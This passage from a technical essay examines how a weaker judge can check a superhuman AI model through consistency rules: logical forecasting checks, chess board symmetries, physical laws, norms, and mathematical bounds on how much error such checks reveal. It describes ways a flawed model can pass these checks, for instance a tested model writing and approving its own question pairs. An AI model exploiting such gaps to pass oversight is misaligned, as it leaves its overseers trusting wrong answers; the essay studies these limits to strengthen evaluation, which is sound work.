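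Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write the title and criteria of each linked question, while ordinary code calculated the dates. For checks that combine separate questions, a language model scored 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the 200 most relevant for each check. This avoided questions about unrelated events, such as whether SpaceX will reach a certain value if Sri Lanka's rice production grows. The model was then called again to reject sets of questions that lacked the intended logical structure.

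The verifying model for the consequence check received worked examples. It should reject the step from "at least half of the world's population will live in Asia" to "Asia will have at least 3 billion residents", because that assumes a figure for the world's population. It should accept the step from an epidemic of over 15 cases per 100,000 people to one of over 10. But the step from "a computer can receive emails" to "it is connected to the internet" is also marked as valid. A computer on an office network with its own mail server can receive emails without the internet, so even this simple example relies on an unstated assumption.

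Faulty links matter more when the forecaster rarely breaks the rule. On questions about events up to 2028, GPT-4o broke the negation rule in 49% of 300 checks, but the consequence rule in only 7%. If 5% of the links for each rule were faulty and each faulty link produced a violation, the 15 false alarms per rule would make up about a tenth of the 147 negation failures but most of the 21 consequence failures.

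Using a model to write the links can also favour the worse forecaster. GPT-4o was one of the models under test. If it wrongly treated two questions as equivalent, it could write them as a paraphrase pair, approve the pair and later pass the check by giving both the same probability. A better forecaster that distinguished between them would fail the check by giving them different probabilities.

A safer design would quote the original question in full and ask whether it will resolve as No. A simple program could write this second question without understanding the subject. Paleka and colleagues considered a similar format for combined questions, which would list the originals separately and state the logical operation. They decided against it partly because forecasters might behave differently when the wording is unnatural. That is reasonable for studying how models forecast, but a judge who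 needs to be certain how the questions are logically related should prefer the awkward wording.

In mathematics, the link between two statements can be hard to prove. In 1985, a judge could have asked a model how likely Fermat's Last Theorem and the modularity conjecture each were to be true. The conjecture is about a family of curves and seemed to belong to a different part of number theory. It implies Fermat's Last Theorem, so the model should give the theorem at least as high a probability. But nobody could certify this link until Ken Ribet proved it in 1986. A judge would need a proof in both directions to treat two such statements as paraphrases.

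A judge can use a stronger model's help without trusting it. If the model writes its proof of the link between questions in a formal language, a separate program can check every step. The judge still has to confirm that the formal statements mean the same as the original questions, but that is usually much easier than finding the proof.

### Rules proposed by models

Researchers increasingly ask language models to propose the rules as well as the linked inputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies on metamorphic testing and language models. In an early study, Luu and colleagues had ChatGPT propose rules for nine programs; some rules were correct, but many were vague, unjustified or wrong. In a later test on 37 programs, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 proposed valid rules that human testers had missed, but also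 plausible rules that were false. A more structured method with expert feedback recovered all 44 rules that experts had identified for a thermal-hydraulic safety program and found 24 more.

Zheng and colleagues warn of a "validity bottleneck", in which models can produce rules faster than anyone can confirm them. They suggest having experts review the rules, testing them against known constraints and asking several models to criticise them. They also recommend using different families of models to write the tests, answer them and mark the answers, since models with similar training may share mistakes.

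Two studies of property-based testing suggest that models have become better at this work. In this method, a tester states a general property that a program should have, and software tries many inputs to find a violation. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), an AI agent examined 100 Python packages and produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56. Human reviewers judged 56% of a sample of these reports valid. Of the 21 reports with the highest scores, 18 were valid. The reviewers' initial agreement was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so deciding what a violation showed (step 4) took discussion even for ordinary software.

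In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), an agent running on Opus 5 did much better. The researchers reported 180 bugs in ten pieces of software, of which developers had confirmed 109 and rejected 3, with 68 still pending. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 56%, because another agent had discarded false alarms and the researchers had read the reports before sending them.

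The software's documentation stated 78% of the properties, and its developers could say whether a reported bug was real. A judge of a superhuman model would have less help, because no manual lists the properties of correct forecasts for 2040 and nobody can confirm an error in them by looking at the code. Also, 54% of the main test conditions concerned a single outcome, so they were not consistency checks.

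Automatic screening has a similar limit. *MR-Coupler* (2026) compares how often a proposed test passes on the original program and on copies with deliberate faults. This makes sense when the original program is mostly correct. But a judge that screened rules against the model under test would tend to remove the rules that the model breaks, including valid ones that had found real errors.

### A chess symmetry with a formal proof

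Chess avoids most of these difficulties. A short program can rotate the board exactly, and the judge can prove from the rules that rotation doesn't change the result. Only the conditions about pawns and castling require some care.

A computer has checked part of this proof. In *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures over Finite Domains*, Janičić, Marić and Maliković (2019) set out to prove that a particular strategy always wins for White in the endgame of king and rook against a lone king. They used symmetry to reduce the number of positions to consider. They worked in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions.

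They numbered the columns and rows of the board from 0 to 7 and defined three reflections of a square (x, y):

- left to right: (x, y) → (7 − x, y)
- top to bottom: (x, y) → (x, 7 − y)
- across the diagonal: (x, y) → (y, x)

These three are enough to produce all eight versions of a board. For example, the left-right reflection followed by the diagonal one takes (x, y) to (y, 7 − x), which is a quarter turn.

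Janičić and colleagues proved that the notions they needed, such as checkmate, are unchanged by each of the three reflections. They found these facts tedious to state but almost trivial to prove, and the software proved most of them automatically. They also proved that any property unchanged by all three reflections holds for every position if it holds for one standard version of each position.

The same reasoning explains why a position and its reflection have the same result under best play. Every legal move on one board has a counterpart on the other, and a checkmate or stalemate remains one after reflection, so we can prove the results match by working backwards from the end of the game.

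The formal proof covers only one endgame, without pawns or castling, and leaves out draws by repetition and the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. It also does not show that a tester's program correctly writes the rotated board in the format an engine reads. But a judge can test that program by hand on a few boards, and a stronger engine does not make this harder.

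Other fields have similarly certain rules. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) notes that testers usually guess their rules, extract them from existing material or collect them from volunteers, so the rules may be false. It argues that mathematical optimisation is a rare exception because it has an endless supply of provable rules. For example, if a delivery company adds a restriction to its route-planning problem, the cheapest solution cannot become cheaper. A judge who knows some mathematics can prove this without an experiment.

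### Adding velocities in 1899

Empirical laws offer no such guarantee. Imagine that a judge in 1899 could question a model that knew more physics than anyone alive. A ship passes the Earth at half the speed of light and shines a lamp forwards. The judge asks for three speeds, and the model answers:

- the light, measured from the ship: 299,792 km/s
- the ship, measured from the Earth: 149,896 km/s
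- the light, measured from the Earth: 299,792 km/s

The judge knows the classical rule for adding velocities. If something moves at speed u relative to a ship, and the ship moves at speed v relative to the Earth in the same direction, its speed relative to the Earth is

w = u + v

By this rule, the last answer should have been 449,688 km/s. The gap is half the speed of light, far too large to come from rounding or noise. The judge would report a serious error, and nearly every physicist of the time would have agreed.

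The model was right. According to Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, velocities in the same direction combine as

w = (u + v) / (1 + uv/c²)

where c is the speed of light. If u = c, this gives w = c for any speed of the ship. Two speeds of half the speed of light combine to 80% of it, not 100%.

The model would have passed the logical checks. It might give a 99% chance that an observer on Earth would measure 299,792 km/s and a 1% chance of any other result, which satisfies negation. It might also give a 40% chance that someone will carry out a suitable test by 1950, a 99% chance of this result if they do, and a 39.6% chance of both, which satisfies the conditional check. These checks don't depend on how velocities combine, so the mistaken law could not cause a false alarm.

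The judge had good evidence for the classical rule, but most of it came from slow objects. If a passenger runs forwards at 10 km/h on a train moving at 100 km/h, the classical and relativistic formulas differ by less than a trillionth of a kilometre per hour, which is too little for any everyday measurement to detect.

Experiments with light had provided warnings. In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau found that moving water adds only about 44% of its own speed to the light passing through it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the expected effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light. But physicists explained these results by adding assumptions about the ether, the medium they believed carried light, so consulting experts would not have protected the judge.

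A weaker rule would have been safer. In 1910 Vladimir Ignatowski showed how much follows from the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all steadily moving observers, together with the assumption that no place, time or direction is special. For motion along a line, velocities must combine as

w = (u + v) / (1 + Kuv)

for some constant K. The classical rule is the case K = 0, and Einstein's is K = 1/c². A judge who did not know K could calculate it from one of the model's answers and test whether the same value fits the others. The lamp gives K = 1/c², and so does the model's answer of 80% for two speeds of half the speed of light. The judge would find no contradiction, but could still catch a model that used different values of K for different questions.

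### Who is to blame for a violation

When a model's answers violate an empirical law, either the model or the law may be wrong. The rarer the model's mistakes, the more likely the law is wrong, so checking a strong model against a slightly faulty rule produces mostly false alarms.

A judge who is sufficiently impressed by a model could use this reasoning to excuse every violation as a discovery. Asking the same model more questions may not settle whether a violation is an error or a discovery, since a model with a deep misconception can be consistently wrong. The judge needs independent evidence, and can at least use the violation to help choose which experiment to run.

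The discovery that mirror symmetry, or parity, does not always hold shows how such a review can work. By the mid-1950s, physicists were puzzled by two particles that seemed identical in mass and lifetime but decayed differently. If parity held, they could not be the same particle. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang reviewed the evidence for parity. They found strong support for it in electromagnetism and in the strong force that holds nuclei together, but no experiment had tested it in the weak interaction, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, so they proposed several tests.

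Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues published one of these tests, an experiment on radioactive decay, in 1957. They cooled radioactive cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and used a magnetic field to line up the spins of its nuclei. In a mirror standing beside an upright spinning nucleus, the nucleus spins the other way, but an electron that flies upwards still flies upwards. If nature obeyed mirror symmetry, equal numbers of electrons would leave in each direction along the spin axis. Wu's team found that more of them left against the direction of the spin than along it.

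The physicist Wolfgang Pauli had been ready to bet a large sum on a symmetrical result, so expertise did not help much here either. Lee and Yang's review is a better model for a judge. They could see that nobody had tested parity conservation in the weak interaction without knowing that it failed there. A weaker judge can often check another law the same way, by asking which experiments support it and under what conditions.

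Physicists then hoped that symmetry would hold if one reflected the system and also replaced every particle with its antiparticle. In 1964 James Cronin, Val Fitch and their colleagues found that this rule fails too, in rare decays of particles called neutral kaons. A judge who had promptly replaced parity with the revised rule would have had false alarms again within a few years.

### A false alarm from probability theory

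Logical relations can also mislead a judge about physics. The best-known example comes from experiments based on a theorem that John Bell published in 1964. A source sends two particles in opposite directions. One experimenter measures either property A or property A′ of the first particle, and another measures either B or B′ of the second. Each measurement gives either +1 or −1.

Suppose the judge asks a model how often the two results will differ, and the model gives the predictions of quantum mechanics for suitably chosen measurements:

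| Measurements | Chance that the results differ |
|---|---|
| A and B | 14.6% |
| A and B′ | 14.6% |
| A′ and B | 14.6% |
| A′ and B′ | 85.4% |

The judge might put the four results in the order A′, B, A, B′ and reason that if the two end results differ, at least one neighbouring pair must differ too. On this reasoning, the chance that A′ and B′ differ can be no more than 43.9%, the sum of the chances that each neighbouring pair differs. The model gave 85.4%, so its answers seem incoherent.

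Physicists usually state the limit in terms of correlations. Let E be the average product of two results, which is 1 if they always agree and −1 if they always differ. The judge's reasoning then implies

E(A, B) + E(A, B′) + E(A′, B) − E(A′, B′) ≤ 2

The model's answers give 2√2, or about 2.83. Experiments, including several since 2015 that closed the main loopholes in earlier tests, agree with the quantum predictions.

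The judge wrongly assumed that all four results exist together in every run, so that each of their 16 combinations has a probability. In 1982 Arthur Fine proved that such a joint distribution exists exactly when all the inequalities of this kind hold. They do not all hold here, so there is no such distribution. But the model's probabilities for any pair of measurements that the experimenters actually make still add up to 100%.

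If the judge mistakenly listed the 16 combinations as the possible outcomes and searched for a Dutch book, it would find bets that seem to guarantee a profit. But each run settles only the bets on one pair of measurements and voids the bets on the other three pairs, so the bettor cannot collect the guaranteed profit.

This is a failure at step 2. The axioms of probability still hold, but the judge linked questions that no single run could answer together. Hilary Putnam argued in 1968 that quantum mechanics gives a reason to revise logic. A more common response is to keep logic and drop the assumption that all four results exist at once.

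The example does not make ordinary logical checks unsafe, because questions about elections and interest rates can all be answered in the same world, whichever ones a judge asks. Conditional questions are a partial exception, but the arbitrage metric handles them by voiding any bet whose condition is not met. A judge who does not understand quantum mechanics can still ask whether one course of events could settle all the questions in a check.

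### Norms and authority

A weaker judge is unusually well placed to certify norms, because an authority can establish a norm by adopting it, whereas a law of nature that people accept may turn out to be false. If a court or government has the authority to decide that a worse criminal record should not improve a defendant's chance of bail, it can adopt that rule even if the model is more intelligent.

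That authority covers only step 1, so the judge still has to know which side each fact favours. The judge also has to read the output, which is easy when it is a decision to grant or deny bail but harder when it is a long opinion that attaches conditions. A violation shows that the model departed from the norm, but people may decide after reading the model's reasons that the norm was bad.

In philosophy, reflective equilibrium means adjusting principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Zheng and colleagues describe Reeq, a testing method based on this idea. When changing a detail such as a person's demographic group makes the tested model's ethical advice inconsistent, another model criticises the advice and the tested model revises it. This changes only the model's judgments. In full reflective equilibrium, people could also revise the principle, and that decision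 should not belong to the model under test.

### The four steps compared

| Kind of rule | Is the rule true? | Can the judge build the link? | Can the judge read the outputs? | What does a violation show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relation | Yes, by proof | Exactly for quoted questions; less reliably for rewritten ones; sometimes only with a difficult proof | Easily for probabilities | An error, if the link is sound and the questions can be settled together |
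| Stipulated symmetry | Yes, by proof from the rules of the game | Exactly, with a program | Easily for scores, once the judge knows whose side they describe | An error in at least one score |
| Empirical law | Probably, under the conditions that experiments have tested | Often exactly, but choosing the right conditions takes expertise | Easily for measurable quantities | An error in the model or a limit of the law |
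| Norm | Yes, if someone with authority has adopted it | Only by knowing which side each fact favours | Easily for yes-or-no decisions | A departure from the norm, which is an error if the norm applies |

Logical relations and stipulated symmetries come out best in the table, but these symmetries exist only in fields with exact rules, such as games and mathematics. For most questions about the world, a judge has to choose between logical relations, which require few assumptions about the subject, and empirical laws, which require more.

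As models improve, it becomes harder to decide whether a violation of a known physical law is the model's error or a limit of the law. People will want a superhuman model's help mainly with untested conditions, where the evidence for any known law is weakest. A law that is uncertain there can still be an excellent check on a routine simulation of water. A judge should therefore treat a violation under familiar conditions as a probable error in the model, and a violation under new conditions as a reason to run an experiment.

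## How much error each kind can see in principle

Even a sound check detects only some errors. A chess engine that scored every position as a draw would pass all the symmetry checks, and a forecaster can satisfy every axiom of probability while knowing nothing about the world. For the main kinds of rule, we can calculate how much error a check reveals and how much it misses.

### The smallest error that a violation proves

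Suppose two positions have the same right score y, and an engine gives them scores a and b that differ by d. Then

d = |a − b| ≤ |a − y| + |b − y|

The two errors add up to at least d, so at least one of them is d/2 or more. The judge cannot prove more than that, because the right score y might lie exactly halfway between the two scores. The actual errors can be far larger. Suppose an engine scores two equivalent boards at 0.6 and 0.7 when the player to move is certain to lose, so y is −1. Its errors are 1.6 and 1.7, but the judge can prove only that at least one of them is 0.05 or more.

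Other rules give similar bounds. For forecasts, we can take the right answers to be the probabilities an ideal forecaster would give. If a model gives a 40% chance of a rate cut by June and a 30% chance of one by December, at least one figure is off by five points or more. If it had given 30% for June and 40% for December, the check would have found no error, however wrong both figures were, because a one-way rule detects only errors that reverse the order.

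When a rule adds and subtracts n answers and the result is off by g, at least one answer is wrong by g/n. The and-or check links four forecasts, so a discrepancy of 20 points proves an error of only 5 points. The conditional check multiplies two answers, which makes the calculation slightly harder. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of the nomination, a 40% chance of the presidency if she is nominated, and a 30% chance of winning both, where the first two figures imply 20%. The smallest error e that could reconcile them satisfies

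(0.5 + e)(0.4 + e) = 0.3 − e

which gives e ≈ 0.051, so at least one of the three forecasts is wrong by about five points.

### Errors shared by a whole orbit

A judge who tests every version of a position can say more. Let f₁, …, fₙ be the model's answers across an orbit, m their average and y the right answer. Then

average of (fᵢ − y)² = (m − y)² + average of (fᵢ − m)²

The left side is the mean squared error. On the right, the first term is the squared error of the average answer, and the second is the spread of the answers around that average. There is no cross term because the deviations from the average sum to zero. The judge knows every fᵢ and can calculate the spread, but needs y to calculate the first term.

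For example, suppose the right answer is 0.3 and a model answers 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7 on the four versions of an input. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. Of this, 0.09 is the squared error of the average answer, 0.6, and 0.01 is the spread of the answers around that average. The check detects only the spread, which is a tenth of the error. If the right answer had been 0.6, the same four answers would have had a mean squared error of 0.01, and the check would have detected all of it. The judge cannot tell which case applies, because the answers are the same in both.

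Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, prove this result in general. They split any model into a symmetric part, which gives the same answer to all versions of an input, and an anti-symmetric part, which averages to zero over each orbit. If the right answers obey the symmetry, replacing the model's answers with their orbit averages reduces the mean squared error by exactly the mean square of the anti-symmetric part. In the example, averaging would change all four answers to 0.6 and cut the error from 0.10 to 0.09. The result also covers answers that should change in a known way, such as forces that rotate with a molecule.

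Some symmetries reveal much more error than others. Elesedy and Zaidi give two extreme cases for linear models, which multiply each of d inputs by a weight and add up the results. If the right answer stays the same when the inputs are put in any order, all the weights must be equal. A check can then detect any error that makes the weights unequal, but not an error in their common value. If the right answer stays the same when the first input changes sign, the first weight must be zero. A check can then detect an error in that weight, but not in the other d − 1.

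For a chess engine, the share of the error that a symmetry reveals also depends on how similar the engine's errors are across the orbit. If the errors on n versions of a board are equally large on average and have a correlation of ρ with each other, the expected visible share of the mean squared error is

(1 − ρ)(n − 1)/n

If the errors on eight versions of a board were unrelated, the check would reveal 87.5% of the error. But an engine that overlooks a defence on one board will probably overlook it on the rotated board too. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the check reveals only about 9%. Measurements by Domina and colleagues suggest that shared errors can make up most of the error in practice, since rotation errors were a minor part of their model's total error.

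The theorem of Elesedy and Zaidi requires every version of an input to be equally common. Suppose a model correctly answers 0.3 when an object is upright but answers 0.7 when it is upside down. The check correctly detects an error, but the error never affects users if they only submit upright objects. Averaging the two answers would then make the model's output worse by replacing the correct 0.3 with 0.5.

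### A better score whatever happens

The questions in a probability check usually have different right answers, so the judge cannot simply average the forecasts. But there is a similar result for the Brier score. Suppose a model gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and a 60% chance of not passing. If the bill passes, the summed squared error is

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

If it fails, the sum is also 0.52. A model that gave 50% to both would score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case, so the judge knows before the vote that the original forecasts will score worse.

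In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove that for any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set that scores better in every possible outcome. No other set of forecasts scores at least as well as a coherent set in every outcome. The theorem holds for every continuous scoring rule that is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score is proper. Someone who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.2425 for saying 65%. Absolute error is not proper, because saying 65% instead of 60% would lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

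De Finetti had already proved the result for squared error. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) explains that he distinguished two senses of coherence. A forecast is coherent in the first sense if no Dutch book can be made against it, and in the second if no rival forecast has a better Brier score in every outcome. The two are equivalent, so a judge who finds a Dutch book also knows that some rival forecast scores better in every outcome.

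On a graph with the chance that the bill passes on one axis and the chance that it does not on the other, the two outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts form the straight line between them. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). Moving the forecast there brings it closer to both outcomes. Its squared distance to each falls by the square of the distance moved, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

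For inequalities, the improvement can be larger than the squared distance but never smaller. Predd and colleagues give an example in which one event requires another, as winning a tournament requires reaching the final. A forecaster gives a team a 95% chance of winning but a 55% chance of reaching the final. The nearest coherent forecast is 75% for both, at a squared distance of 0.08.

| Outcome | Penalty for 95% and 55% | Penalty for 75% and 75% | Improvement |
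|---|---|---|---|
| The team wins | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| It loses the final | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| It never reaches the final | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

The guaranteed improvement can still be a small part of the error. Suppose the bill really has a 90% chance of passing. An ideal forecaster would give 90% and 10%, with an expected penalty of 0.18. The model that gave 60% and 60% has an expected penalty of 0.52, which is 0.34 worse. Changing its forecasts to 50% and 50% removes 0.02 of this excess, so the coherence check reveals about 6% of the avoidable error.

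### What ignorance can pass

A model that gives the same probability to every question has obviously learned nothing about the world. The ten checks of Paleka and colleagues would detect some of these models more easily than others:

| Check | Constant answers that pass |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase, consequence, and-or, and, or, expected evidence | Any |
| Negation | 50% only |
| But | 0% only |
| Conditional, chained conditional | 0% and 100% only |

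A constant 50% therefore fails three of the ten checks. It fails "but", for example, because P and "Q and not P" add up to 100%, while "P or Q" gets only 50%. A constant 0% passes every check except negation. No constant passes all ten, because only 50% passes negation and only 0% passes "but".

A forecaster's model of the world can be consistent and still be useless. Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks is difficult without a consistent model, which is plausible, but a forecaster could have one that treats every basic question as an independent toss of a fair coin. It would give 50% to P, 50% to Q given P, 25% to "P and Q" and 75% to "P or Q". If no basic question implies another, it would pass all ten checks exactly, and any other logical check too.

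Negation has the same mathematical structure as a symmetry. The model that gave 60% to both a statement and its negation has in effect given two answers, 60% and 40%, to the same question. These answers form an orbit of two, with an average of 50% and a spread of 0.01. Over two questions the improvement is 0.02, the same as in the Brier calculation. Paleka and colleagues likewise obtain their arbitrage formula for negation from the one for paraphrase, by replacing the second forecast with 1 minus that forecast. As with rotation, the judge cannot detect an error that affects both versions equally, so a model passes whether it gives 90% and 10% or 10% and 90%.

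The conditional check requires the right relation between a model's answers to three different questions, so a model that always answers 50% fails it. A model with wrong answers can still pass if its errors offset each other. If the right probabilities are 50% for the nomination, 40% for the presidency given the nomination and 20% for both, a model that answers 80%, 25% and 20% passes, although its first answer is wrong by 30 points.

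We can see how much logic can check by counting the numbers it leaves free. Three logically unrelated events can turn out in eight combinations. A judge can combine the events with "and", "or" and "not" to build 254 different questions, excluding those certain to be true or false. A coherent forecaster's answers to all 254 follow from the probabilities of the eight combinations. These must add up to 1, so only seven are free. Checks on the full set would therefore detect almost any careless mistake. But the forecaster's knowledge of the events lies entirely in its choice of the eight probabilities, and logic requires only that they are not negative and add up to 1.

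### Rules that determine the answer

A rule from the field can sometimes determine the answer completely. In rock, paper, scissors, swapping the two players leaves the game unchanged but reverses the sign of its value v, so v = −v, which means v = 0. Most inputs are not symmetrical enough for this argument, but some fields have a more powerful rule that links each answer to the answers for simpler cases, until it reaches cases whose answers are already known.

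Chess has such a rule. Let v(x) be the value of position x under best play for the player whose turn it is. That player will choose the best available move, so

v(x) = max over legal moves of [ −v(position after the move) ]

The rules of the game set the value of a final position at −1 for a player who has been checkmated and 0 for a draw. Together with the equation, these values determine the value of every other position. Suppose an evaluator satisfies the equation everywhere and scores the final positions correctly, but still gets some values wrong. Among the positions it gets wrong, take one whose longest possible continuation is shortest. Every position one move later has a shorter longest continuation, so its value must be right. The equation then makes the value of the chosen position right too, which is a contradiction.

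This argument is called backward induction. It requires every game to end, so a position must include whatever the draw rules depend on, such as earlier repetitions. If two positions could lead only to each other forever, values of 0.9 and −0.9 would satisfy the equation as well as 0 and 0. Programmers use the same reasoning to build endgame tablebases, which list the result of best play from every position with up to seven pieces. Chess as a whole has far too many positions for this, but a judge can test the equation at any one position by having the engine score the position after each legal move.

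The recommended-move check of Fluri and colleagues tests only part of the equation, because it leaves out the moves that the engine rejected. The difference can be seen in a small game where two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The table gives the correct values for the player to move and the values from a faulty evaluator.

| Counters left | Right value | Faulty value | Recommended move | Recommended-move check | Full equation |
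|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | none | – | – |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | take one | passes | passes |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | take one | passes | fails |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | take one | passes | passes |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | take two | passes | passes |

With two counters left, the evaluator overlooks that taking both wins immediately. It scores the position as lost and recommends taking one, which does lose, so its scores before and after the move agree. Checking the full equation reveals the error because the equation also includes the winning move. With three counters left, the value is wrong but satisfies even the full equation, because it follows correctly from the mistake at two. With four, the value is right for the wrong reason, and the recommended move turns a won position into a lost one. A judge who tested only piles of three or more would find nothing wrong.

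Tolerances weaken the argument further. In the recommended-move check, Fluri and colleagues allow for a drift of about 1/N, where N is the number of turns left in the game. This is reasonable for a single move, but a discrepancy of 1/N at each of N turns can add up to 1, the whole difference between a draw and a win. A judge who allows that much at every turn could therefore test the full equation at every position and still not determine who is winning.

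Road networks, like chess, have rules of this kind. The shortest distance from a town to a destination is the length of the road to a neighbouring town plus the shortest distance from there, using whichever neighbour gives the smallest total. If every road has a positive length and the distance from the destination to itself is zero, this rule determines all the distances. Chen and colleagues' check, which swaps the start and end, would not detect a program that doubled every distance.

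Forecasts seem to follow a similar rule. The expected-evidence check requires today's probability to equal the average of the probabilities that the forecaster would give after each possible piece of news, weighted by how likely that news is. Once the event is settled, the probability must be 1 or 0. The judge can get the legal moves from the rules of chess, but nobody can look up these weights, so the judge has to take them from the forecaster. A forecaster can therefore justify almost any probability today by choosing suitable weights. In backgammon, where the odds of each dice roll are known, the same kind of average does determine the value of a position.

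### The linearity test

Even when a rule narrows the possible answers, a judge can usually check only a tiny sample of cases. For some mathematical rules, computer scientists have worked out exactly how much a sample can show. The best-known example is a test by Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld for programs that should compute a linear function.

In the simplest version, the program takes a string of n bits and returns one bit. Strings are added position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0, so 1100 + 1010 = 0110. A function f is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. This is the same as saying that f picks a fixed set of positions and reports whether the number of 1s in them is odd. The test has three steps, which O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, lists as follows:

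1. Choose x and y at random.
2. Ask the program for f(x), f(y) and f(x + y).
3. Accept if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), and reject otherwise.

A linear function always passes the linearity test, and a function that usually passes must be nearly linear. Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues proved in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two* that if f disagrees with every linear function on at least a fraction δ of inputs, a single test rejects it with probability at least δ.

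O'Donnell gives a short proof. For each linear function, let c be the fraction of inputs on which f agrees with it minus the fraction on which f disagrees. The squares of the c values over all linear functions add up to 1, and the probability that f passes is ½ + ½ × (the sum of their cubes). The sum of the cubes is at most the largest c times the sum of the squares, which equals the largest c. The nearest linear function has the largest c, 1 − 2δ, so f passes with probability at most ½ + ½(1 − 2δ) = 1 − δ.

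This guarantee is much stronger than the one a judge gets from most consistency checks. If f differed from every linear function on at least 1% of its inputs, it would pass 300 random tests with probability at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The number of tests does not depend on n, so 300 are enough even for strings of 100 bits, which have about 10³⁰ possible values. When the error rate δ is small, the true rejection rate per test is higher than δ, because each test involves three inputs. Bellare and colleagues cite an earlier bound of 3δ − 6δ², which gives 2.9% for δ = 1%. *Breaking the ε-Soundness Bound of the Linearity Test over GF(2)*, by Kaufman, Litsyn and Xie, later improved the bound for functions that are very far from linear.

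But passing the test only shows that f is close to some linear function, and O'Donnell points out that there are 2ⁿ of them. Any two disagree on exactly half of all inputs. A program that always returns 0 is linear, so it passes every time, much like the forecaster that answers 0% to nearly every check.

When several functions satisfy the same relation, one more fact about the intended function can distinguish it from the others. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarises how Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld tested programs that find the remainder when x is divided by R. Such a program should satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), with addition modulo R. A program that finds the remainder of 2x also satisfies this rule, as does one that always returns 0. They therefore added a neighbour test, which checks that f(x + 1) = f(x) + 1. The first rule implies that f(x) is x times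 f(1), and the second requires f(1) to be 1, so only the intended function satisfies both.

The judge can also correct the mistakes of a program that is nearly linear. In O'Donnell's method, the judge finds the right value at x by choosing a random y and calculating f(y) + f(x + y). If the program agrees with a linear function on 99% of inputs, this sum equals that function's value at x at least 98% of the time, even if the program is wrong at x. Repeating the calculation with different values of y and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

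The guarantee can disappear when a test allows approximate answers. Kiwi, Magniez and Santha studied programs that return real numbers in *Approximate Testing with Error Relative to Input Size*. If f(x + y) always differs from f(x) + f(y) by less than some fixed amount, f stays within a fixed distance of a linear function. This is no longer true if the allowed difference grows in proportion to the inputs. Their example is f(x) = x log₂(x + 1) for positive x, where f(x + y) never differs from f(x) + f(y) by more than x + y. Yet f(x)/x rises from 1 at x = 1 to about 10 at x = 1,000 and keeps growing, so no linear function stays close to f.

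Chess has no guarantee like the one for linear functions, even with exact answers. In a nearly linear function, each input appears in a great many possible tests, and a wrong bit causes violations in the tests that include it. In a game, a long chain of values can be wrong with only one violation. Suppose that in the counter game each player must take exactly one counter. An evaluator that wrongly scores a pile of one as lost, but applies the rule correctly to every larger pile, gets the value of every pile from 1 to 1,000 wrong while breaking the rule once. A judge who tested 300 of these piles at random would miss the violation 70% of the time. The judge would be certain to find it by starting at any pile and following the play to the end, because the evaluator must break the rule somewhere between a wrong value and the final result.

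## Which kind catches more errors in practice

Experiments are needed to find out which errors real models make, because calculations can only show which errors a check is able to detect. Researchers have run many, but the experiments measure at least four different things.

### Four meanings of "catches more"

The violation rate, the share of checks that flag a contradiction, is the easiest to measure because it requires no known answers. But it includes false alarms and does not show how many errors the checks missed.

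The catch rate is the share of known errors that a check flags. It is the closest measure to what a judge wants, but calculating it requires knowing the right answers. The judge also needs to know how many of the flags are real errors, since a check that flagged everything would have a catch rate of 100%.

Researchers can also measure whether models that break a rule more often are less accurate. This correlation helps a judge choose between models, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong. The rule that a model breaks most often isn't always the one whose violations correlate most strongly with accuracy. On market questions, for example, o1-mini broke the negation rule more often than the conditional rule, but violations of the conditional rule correlated more strongly with the Brier score.

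The last measure is severity. A hundred small discrepancies in a chess engine's scores may matter less than one overlooked checkmate.

### Why rates from different studies don't compare

Fluri and colleagues found strong negation violations in 10.9% of GPT-4's forecast pairs, but Leela's scores differed by more than 0.25 on only 0.6% of transformed boards. These rates don't show that negation is the better check, because Leela is superhuman at chess and probably had fewer large errors to find. The thresholds are also arbitrary. Lowering Leela's from 0.25 to 0.05 raises its rate to 20.2%, nearly twice GPT-4's. The rates also depend on the choice of inputs, as the dispute over Stockfish showed.

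Cho and colleagues removed one of these difficulties by testing all their rules on the same three models. The table shows some of their violation rates.

| Rule | Task | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| If A implies B and B implies C, then A does not contradict C | Inference | 0% |
| Two premises that each imply a conclusion still imply it when joined | Inference | 2% |
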